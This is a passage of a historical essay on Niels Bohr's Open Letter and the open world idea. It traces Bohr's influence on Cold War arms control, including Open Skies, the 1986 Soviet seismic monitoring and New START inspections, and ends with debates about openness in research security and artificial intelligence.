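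Gowing had the best evidence because she could use the British government's documents, and she printed the aide-mémoire in which Roosevelt and Churchill turned against Bohr. Bohr himself had been very discreet. Oppenheimer told his audience at Los Alamos that Bohr never quoted anything Roosevelt or anyone else had said to him, only his own words. In a note to his lectures in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer praised Gowing's "thoughtful and understanding account" of what Bohr did and thought. She judged that telling the Russians about the bomb during the war might have made no difference, but that keeping it from them doomed the later attempts at control.

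American historians turned to Roosevelt's motives. Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that the President understood the choice Bohr was putting to him and preferred to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American advantage in dealing with the Soviet Union after the war. On this reading, a more courteous Churchill or a clearer Bohr would have made little difference. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, stressed in *Danger and Survival* (1988) how few advisers Roosevelt had let into the decision. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a President who has decided to keep a monopoly has little reason to invite debate about it.

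The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* (2002) explains that in 1998 the Bohr family made available the Bohr Political Papers, which document Bohr's efforts for an open world during and after the war. Finn Aaserud, the Archive's director, drew on these papers for a 47-page article in 1999 and for volume 11 of Bohr's *Collected Works* (2005), which covers his political activities.

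Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's Political Crusade during World War II* (2003), shows that the idea of an open world matured during Bohr's wartime exile and drove what he calls a crusade to win over statesmen. In his 2006 talk, he added that the Open Letter merged the public and confidential campaigns that Bohr had previously kept apart. This helps explain why the letter, part appeal and part dossier, is so awkward to read.

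In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Christian Joas describes the making of the letter on three timescales. Bohr's convictions came from decades of work for international science and for science in Denmark. From 1943, the prospect of a post-war settlement and then the early Cold War shaped what the letter says. In the months around 1950, physicists were trying to rebuild scientific collaboration in Europe, and Joas sees the founding of CERN in particular as part of the letter's immediate context.

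The Federation's July newsletter gives Joas some support. On the same page as its discussion of Bohr's letter, it reports that at a UNESCO meeting in Italy the American physicist I. I. Rabi had proposed a nuclear physics laboratory for Western Europe. Bohr was therefore writing about openness just as his colleagues began to plan an institution that would practise it. But Western European countries could share physics with one another without reaching any agreement with Moscow. The plans for CERN explain more about why Bohr was hopeful in 1950 than about what he was asking governments to do.

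Nielsen and Andersen, in *Fysikerne mellem videnskab og politik* (2024), compare Bohr with other physicists who tried to influence the arms race. Arthur Compton also believed that the ethos of science offered hope of peace, but he expected the bomb itself to prevent another world war. Bohr's internationalism came from his institute, and he thought it required wide openness and steady diplomacy by the scientists themselves. Linus Pauling appealed to the public and called all nuclear testing a crime. Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe stayed close to government, but had to accept deterrence and a role as technical experts. Bohr accepted neither and kept his independence, but he had very little influence after 1944.

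A philosophical reading also traces the argument to complementarity, Bohr's idea that a full account can require descriptions that exclude each other. An electron, for example, behaves like a wave in one experiment and like a particle in another, and no single experiment shows both. Bohr similarly described the bomb as both a terrible menace and a unique opportunity to change how nations deal with each other. Oppenheimer noticed the resemblance and recalled that Bohr also spoke of a complementarity between love and justice.

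Complementarity probably describes Bohr's habits of mind correctly, but it explains only some of his politics. Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant also concluded that international control offered the only hopeful future, and they did so without relying on quantum theory. Complementarity may better explain why Bohr stayed so hopeful about the Soviet Union, a question central to the dispute over whether the West missed a chance.

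Philip Ball's new biography, *The Man Who Broke Reality*, covers Bohr's response to the atomic age. Owens (2026) reports in *Reconstructing Niels Bohr* that Ball cites oral history interviews about fifty times, including interviews with Bohr and his wife Margrethe.

### Was a real chance missed?

Shortly before he died, John Anderson told Oppenheimer that he had never been reconciled to the rejection of Bohr's advice. But Oppenheimer said that nobody could tell whether early action would have changed history, and that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope on that score".

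He immediately qualified this by adding that Bohr had wanted to create a new situation, which Bohr had once jokingly called "another experimental arrangement". If what we observe depends on how we set up the experiment, Stalin's behaviour towards allies who were hiding a bomb from him does not settle how he would have behaved if they had told him about it. This is a fair point about evidence, but it could be used to defend almost any hope, and Stalin had been suspicious and ruthless in many different situations.

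Soviet spying makes Bohr's hope look weaker. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, reached Los Alamos in August 1944, the month Bohr met Roosevelt. He passed the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, and a British court convicted him early in 1950, as *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* recounts. The Soviet Union had run a small bomb project since 1943, and Stalin made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima. Stalin was already getting much of what Bohr thought the West could trade for openness, without giving anything in return. He also showed little interest in talking. When James Byrnes, then Secretary of State, went to Moscow in late 1945 to propose a UN commission on atomic energy, he feared that the Russians would ask him how to make a bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that they were "much less eager to talk about it than he was".

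The same spying strengthens the case that the Americans would have given away almost nothing by approaching Stalin. He already knew about the project, and Bohr did not propose to hand over designs at that stage. The Americans' silence, however, showed Stalin that his allies were keeping a major weapon from him, which was the source of distrust Bohr had warned about.

Acting on Bohr's proposal would have caused Roosevelt some political difficulty. The 1943 Quebec Agreement barred Britain and the United States from sharing information about the bomb with anyone else without each other's consent, so Roosevelt would have had to persuade or overrule Churchill in the middle of the war. He would also have given up the surprise that Sherwin thinks he valued. These obstacles seem small beside the danger Bohr was describing, even if his chance of success was slight.

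Oppenheimer thought the main benefit of following Bohr's advice would have been in the United States. If the country had followed it wisely and discreetly, he said, Americans might have lost their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy" and their sense of omnipotence, which he called "blasphemous" in print and "sleazy" in the Los Alamos text. This is plausible, because people who knew that the Russians could build a bomb might have been less shocked by the Soviet test in 1949 and less inclined to blame it entirely on spies. But this benefit would have been much smaller than an open world. Oppenheimer still thought the attempt worth making. In a 1965 television documentary, an interviewer asked him about Senator Robert Kennedy's proposal for talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen and Andersen quote his reply that it was twenty years too late, and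 should have been done the day after the first bomb test.

On this evidence, Roosevelt and Churchill missed a low-risk chance to find out what Stalin would do, but they probably could not have prevented the arms race. Stalin would almost certainly have wanted his own bomb whatever they told him. The case for a missed chance is even weaker for 1950. By the time Bohr released his letter, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the Fuchs trial had made any talk of sharing secrets politically unacceptable in Washington, and that spring Stalin had approved the North Korean attack.

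## Did the open world idea influence arms control and later debates?

In April 1952 the State Department appointed the next official American group to study disarmament, a panel of five consultants led by Oppenheimer. He and another member, Vannevar Bush, knew Bohr's arguments at first hand. Bush had handled Bohr's papers in 1944 and 1945. The panel was probably the most direct route the open world idea would have into American policy.

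### Candour, Geneva and Open Skies

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record two proposals from a session on 6 May. Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that each side let a neutral UN commission inspect a single factory or arms installation. This would test whether such inspections could work and show the world whether both sides were sincere. Bohr had proposed no such step between a common declaration and full openness. Bush preferred an agreement that needed no inspectors, in which both countries would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. He was in effect trying to work around the closed borders that Bohr wanted to open. The minutes do not connect either proposal with Bohr.

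The panel reported in January 1953 and called for less nuclear secrecy towards the American public. That summer, Oppenheimer (1953) argued publicly for this in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He wanted the government to tell citizens roughly how many bombs it had, what they could do, and how far the Soviet Union had got. To illustrate the effect of secrecy on policy, he reported that a senior air defence officer had said the plan was to protect the bomber force and not really the country. Oppenheimer thought such follies arose when even those who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with. He believed Soviet analysts could already work out most of what he wanted published, and that it was good for peace if they did.

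That last belief is close to Bohr's, but Oppenheimer does not mention him in the article and asks for much less than an open world. He wanted candour within America and towards its allies, and he described the proposals of 1946 as long dead. He had discussed these questions with Bohr for years, so it is hard to doubt that Bohr had some influence on his thinking. But Oppenheimer's own experience of official secrecy could equally well have led him to the same recommendation.

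President Eisenhower liked the call for candour. His staff planned a series of broadcasts about the arms race and then dropped it, but the work led to his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953 and then to the Geneva conference on peaceful atomic energy in August 1955. Bohr spoke at Geneva, though Eisenhower had not mentioned him in the 1953 speech. Scientists at the conference presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret, but information about bombs and military plans remained secret. Sharing peaceful technology also carried a risk. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

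Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal looks much more like Bohr's. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. This was a public, mutual offer from the stronger power, it dealt directly with military preparations, and it was awkward to refuse. But it came from advisers brought together by Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential aide, and their main worry was surprise attack. Eisenhower did not name Bohr when he presented it. Khrushchev dismissed the plan as spying and did not suffer the political damage Bohr had expected from a refusal. Within a year, American U-2 aircraft were photographing the Soviet Union without Soviet permission.

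### Velikhov's offer in Copenhagen

The best-documented link between Bohr and arms control dates from the centenary of his birth. The University of Copenhagen's *About the "Open World" series* lists five conferences on his idea, the first in 1985. The guests that October included Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists. The federation had sent out copies of Bohr's letter in 1950.

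Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and officials hinted that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) gives the fullest account of what Velikhov said in Copenhagen. He suggested that the Soviet Union might invite "a credible third party" to check. He did not specify Americans, and von Hippel's earlier account in *Arms Control Physics* also mentions only an outside group.

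Other people were already working on the same idea. Early in 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for monitoring stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the plan unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up until a colleague suggested going through the Academy. At a workshop in Moscow that May, two rival groups dropped out because their plans needed the American government's co-operation. The NRDC, which did not need it, signed an agreement with the Academy.

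By July, seismologists from the University of California were working in Kazakhstan, within 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. Gorbachev had not yet consulted the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. When he did, the hardliners objected so strongly that he suggested calling the project off. Velikhov told von Hippel he had replied that the seismologists were already there.

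The first records showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. They revealed little about any cheating before July, but they were politically useful at once, and supporters of a test ban displayed them in Congress. The stations also helped answer opponents of a ban, who argued that a country could hide a small test behind an earthquake. Earthquakes shake the ground mostly at low frequencies, so filtering these out can reveal the sharper signal of an explosion. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording in which filtering had exposed a Soviet test with a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That recording was made in Norway and needed no Soviet permission, but stations inside the Soviet Union were likely to detect still smaller explosions. Physics Today (1989) printed the project's record of a chemical explosion of only ten tons, detected from 650 kilometres away.

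In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union continued its own halt. Reagan did not stop American testing, and Gorbachev allowed Soviet tests to resume in February 1987. In *An appreciation*, written after Velikhov's death, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) connect the Kazakhstan stations to the 1992 law with which Congress phased out American testing, and that law to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. The first connection is convincing, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and the case for designing new warheads was much weaker, so Congress had other reasons to stop testing. The treaty has still not come into force, because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it.

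### The radar, the laser and the warhead

Velikhov and the NRDC then arranged more visits, with American congressmen and reporters. In 1987 a group visited a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar covering the interior could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar broke this rule, and the Soviet government began to tear it down about three years later. American satellites had spotted it in 1983, however, and Washington had been pressing for its removal since then, so the visitors confirmed a known violation and made it harder to deny.

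In July 1989, visitors to a plutonium plant in the closed city now called Ozersk saw that reactors were shutting down. On the same trip, they saw a laser at the Sary Shagan test site in Kazakhstan and found that it could not destroy satellites, as the US Defense Department had claimed it could. Of all the visits, the one to the laser fits Bohr's argument best, because Americans had imagined the worst about something they could not see, and seeing it removed the fear.

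The tour ended on the Black Sea, with an experiment on the cruiser *Slava*. American negotiators were refusing to include nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea in a new strategic arms treaty, arguing that nobody could tell them from ordinary ones. To prove otherwise, the Soviet side left one nuclear-armed missile in a launch tube for the scientists to examine. The American scientists placed a detector on the tube, directly above the warhead, and measured the warhead's gamma rays for tens of minutes. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies, so the measurements clearly showed uranium and plutonium. Soviet physicists detected neutrons, which plutonium also emits, from a helicopter up to 70 metres away.

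Von Hippel and Kurokawa call the result a mixed success. The gamma-ray method worked, but it required inspectors to sit on top of another navy's missile, and it revealed a lot. Yuli Khariton, who had directed the first Soviet weapons laboratory for more than forty years, had objected that the Americans might work out the warhead's design. Weapon designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California did find a design that matched the measurements fairly well. Von Hippel doubts that this harmed Soviet security, but it is an example of Coe and Vaynman's problem, that an inspection may expose more than the inspected state can safely show. The helicopter method revealed less. Soviet physicists later told von Hippel that they had already tried it on American ships, and showed him photographs of the sailors waving.

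The Soviet side did not win its argument despite the experiment. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 left these missiles out, and the two governments settled for a separate limit of 880 each and a yearly exchange of numbers.

### How much of this was Bohr's doing?

In an abstract for the 2025 Open World Conference, von Hippel concludes from these episodes that "Bohr was right" and that serious nuclear disarmament needs the trust that openness builds. He knows the evidence very well, but he helped run the campaign he is judging. He is also a grandson of James Franck, a physicist who found refuge at Bohr's institute in 1934.

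Bohr played a small part in this story. A conference marking his centenary brought von Hippel and Velikhov together, and its subject was the letter. Yet in von Hippel's accounts of their conversation, Velikhov was answering American charges of cheating, and von Hippel does not report that he appealed to Bohr. The two had known each other since 1983, and Cochran had a similar plan, so the monitoring would probably have happened without the conference. Bohr's institute may have mattered more than his letter. Von Hippel points out that physicists before the war, with Bohr as their leading figure, worked together with little regard for borders, and that fusion researchers revived this practice after Stalin's death. Velikhov had often visited Princeton's fusion laboratory, and he wore a Princeton tie to meet the Americans in Moscow.

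Gorbachev is a much stronger rival explanation. He had halted testing two months before the Copenhagen meeting. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 and accepted on-site inspection as part of the plan, and that September his diplomats agreed to foreign inspections of military exercises on Soviet soil. Von Hippel's account supports this explanation, since Velikhov's dramatic events were partly meant to help Gorbachev against Soviet hardliners. Gorbachev already wanted agreements, and openness helped him get them. A leader who did not want them would probably not have let the seismologists stay.

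Bohr had also imagined a different order of events. He had asked the United States, as the leading and more open power, to make the first offer, though he said he would welcome a first move "from any side". In 1986 the Soviet Union, the closed society, went first, without waiting for the American government to reciprocate. A newspaper report that July, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, described plans for three Soviet-staffed stations around the Nevada test site, but these too were part of the private agreement.

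Satellites are a problem for Bohr's argument too. From 1960 they gave the United States a view of Soviet missile sites that no Soviet leader had agreed to. In 1972 the two governments signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, which relied on satellites and other remote sensors for checking, so neither side had to open its borders. During the 1980s von Hippel took Soviet diplomats copies of a Pentagon booklet with drawings based on satellite photographs of Soviet bases. One of them exclaimed that their own defence ministry "doesn't let us have this kind of information". But silos and bombers are much easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile. The deeper cuts of 1987 and 1991 involved inspectors, which supports a modest version of Bohr's claim, that some kinds of disarmament require states to agree to be observed.

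Physicists also pressed for nuclear openness in South America, where Gorbachev played no part. In December 1983 the physics societies of Argentina and Brazil, two countries with secret uranium enrichment programmes, asked their governments for mutual nuclear controls. The two countries' presidents later visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 both governments agreed to international inspection. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*, place these physicists in a tradition that includes Bohr, but they give most of the credit to the end of military rule in both countries, which came before the openness and made it possible.

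### Nuclear transparency in 2026

Ukrainian missiles sank the *Slava*, by then renamed the *Moskva*, in April 2022. The openness it had stood for was disappearing well before that. Visits to Russian weapons laboratories virtually ended after Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, because Russian intelligence officials thought the visitors were seeking secrets.

Governments revived Eisenhower's proposal after the Cold War as the Treaty on Open Skies, which they signed in 1992 and brought into force in 2002. It lets members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. Together they own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. The treaty still binds the remaining members, most of them European.

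New START, which took effect in 2011, let the United States and Russia each carry out up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which satellites cannot do. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in August 2022, and Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty in February 2023. Nine years of inspections had not built enough trust for the two sides to keep cooperating during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last agreed limits on the two countries' strategic weapons and the right to inspect them.

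Governments are also telling their own citizens less. Britain, for example, announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its operational stockpile. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, described the trend at the 2025 conference. Some countries released a lot of information during the Cold War and more in the decade after it, but fears about proliferation and the attacks of September 2001 reversed this, and officials reclassified some documents. Kristensen thinks secrecy has become excessive again over the past ten years as relations have worsened. He accepts that some facts must stay secret, but argues that transparency matters more when relations are bad because governments that lack information tend to assume the worst.

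Private researchers can partly make up for this. In 2021 Kristensen and a colleague used commercial satellite images to find a large field of missile silos under construction in western China. The images did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, or what the Chinese government meant to do with them. Bohr wanted openness to settle such questions, which observers still cannot do without the other side's help.

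### Research security and artificial intelligence

People now cite the letter mostly in arguments about science, and few cite it for its proposal about arms factories. Before the 2013 conference, Ole Wæver, a professor of international politics in Copenhagen, told ScienceNordic that even the world's greatest physicist would be unlikely to achieve anything today by writing to the UN. He and his colleagues still drafted a new open letter, which they wanted to set out a structure through which governments would hear scientists' warnings. The University of Copenhagen's *Niels Bohr Conference 2013* (2013) page reported afterwards that they were still trying to get it published in a journal.

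The fifth conference, in November 2025, marked the letter's seventy-fifth anniversary. Bohr's grandson Tomas Bohr, Christian Joas and the historian Helle Porsdam edited a volume of its papers, *Open World?*, for the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters. Agenda Bookshop lists the publication date as 1 November 2026.

Christina Egelund, the Danish science minister, who opened the conference, claimed in *History proved him right* (Egelund, 2025) that dialogue and trust lay behind every major step towards peace, and secrecy, suspicion and fear behind every major failure. This is far too sweeping, since the first strategic arms agreements relied heavily on spy satellites and secret talks helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. Her policy also differs from Bohr's. She wants Europe to open its doors "wisely", to trusted partners and to nations that share its ideals. Bohr addressed his offer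 to Stalin's Soviet Union, and an open world limited to friends would have done nothing about the danger he had in mind.

Danish universities face this difficulty in their dealings with China. The University Post's *Can openness save us?* reported after the conference that the government had tightened controls on research with Chinese partners in January 2025, after warnings about espionage. Wæver and Theis Lange, one of the organisers, worry that researchers will now avoid all Chinese projects, even harmless ones, to be safe. Lange accepts that scientists cannot share everything with everyone, but wants the discussion to start from openness. The article credits Bohr with the view that too much openness can be as dangerous as too much secrecy. That view is sensible, but he did not express it in the letter.

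Wæver's contribution to the Open World Conference is the most careful attempt to apply Bohr's reasoning to new technologies. He thinks Bohr could predict the arms race because he understood the physics, and that anyone doing the same for a new technology needs similar knowledge of its field. Openness may make a technology safer or more dangerous. Wæver would therefore ask, field by field, whether the danger grows when more people have the technology or shrinks when everyone can see what the others are doing. He would also compare attack and defence, both in a sudden crisis and over a long competition, before deciding what kind of openness is realistic.

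The case for openness seems to differ across his three main examples. One form of climate engineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A country that tried this in secret might be blamed for every drought that followed, so the case for openness about plans and experiments is strong. In quantum computing, a government close to breaking current codes would gain most by keeping its progress secret, while everyone else would want enough warning to change their codes. Klaus Mølmer, a quantum physicist who also spoke at the conference, argued that security restrictions are already slowing the research they are supposed to protect.

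The idea is harder to apply to artificial intelligence, because people use "openness" to mean at least two things. One is sharing information about what a system can do, how its developers have tested it and what has gone wrong. The other is sharing the means to build or misuse it, such as the trained model or instructions for a biological weapon. In Copenhagen, the computer scientist Isabelle Augenstein argued for the first kind, because researchers now build on language models that only a few developers know much about, and so cannot check exaggerated claims about performance. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", though its signatories admit they disagree about how to manage and release open-source AI. They argue much as Bohr did, but they draw on experience with software, not on his letter.

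*What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?*, by Jogalekar, cites Bohr and argues that the Cold War refuted the belief that states become safer by keeping crucial technology secret, since nine of them acquired nuclear weapons. That shows that secrecy failed to preserve a monopoly, but not that it was useless, because nine is far fewer than the 25 countries that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb within about a decade. Pakistan's programme also gained a great deal from centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Publishing know-how of this kind would have helped the bomb spread even further.

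An AI developer can publish test results and accident reports, or let outside inspectors examine a system, without releasing the model. Even test results need some care, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability may teach others how to produce it. The American board's 1946 approach of releasing atomic information in stages is a better guide here than the Open Letter.
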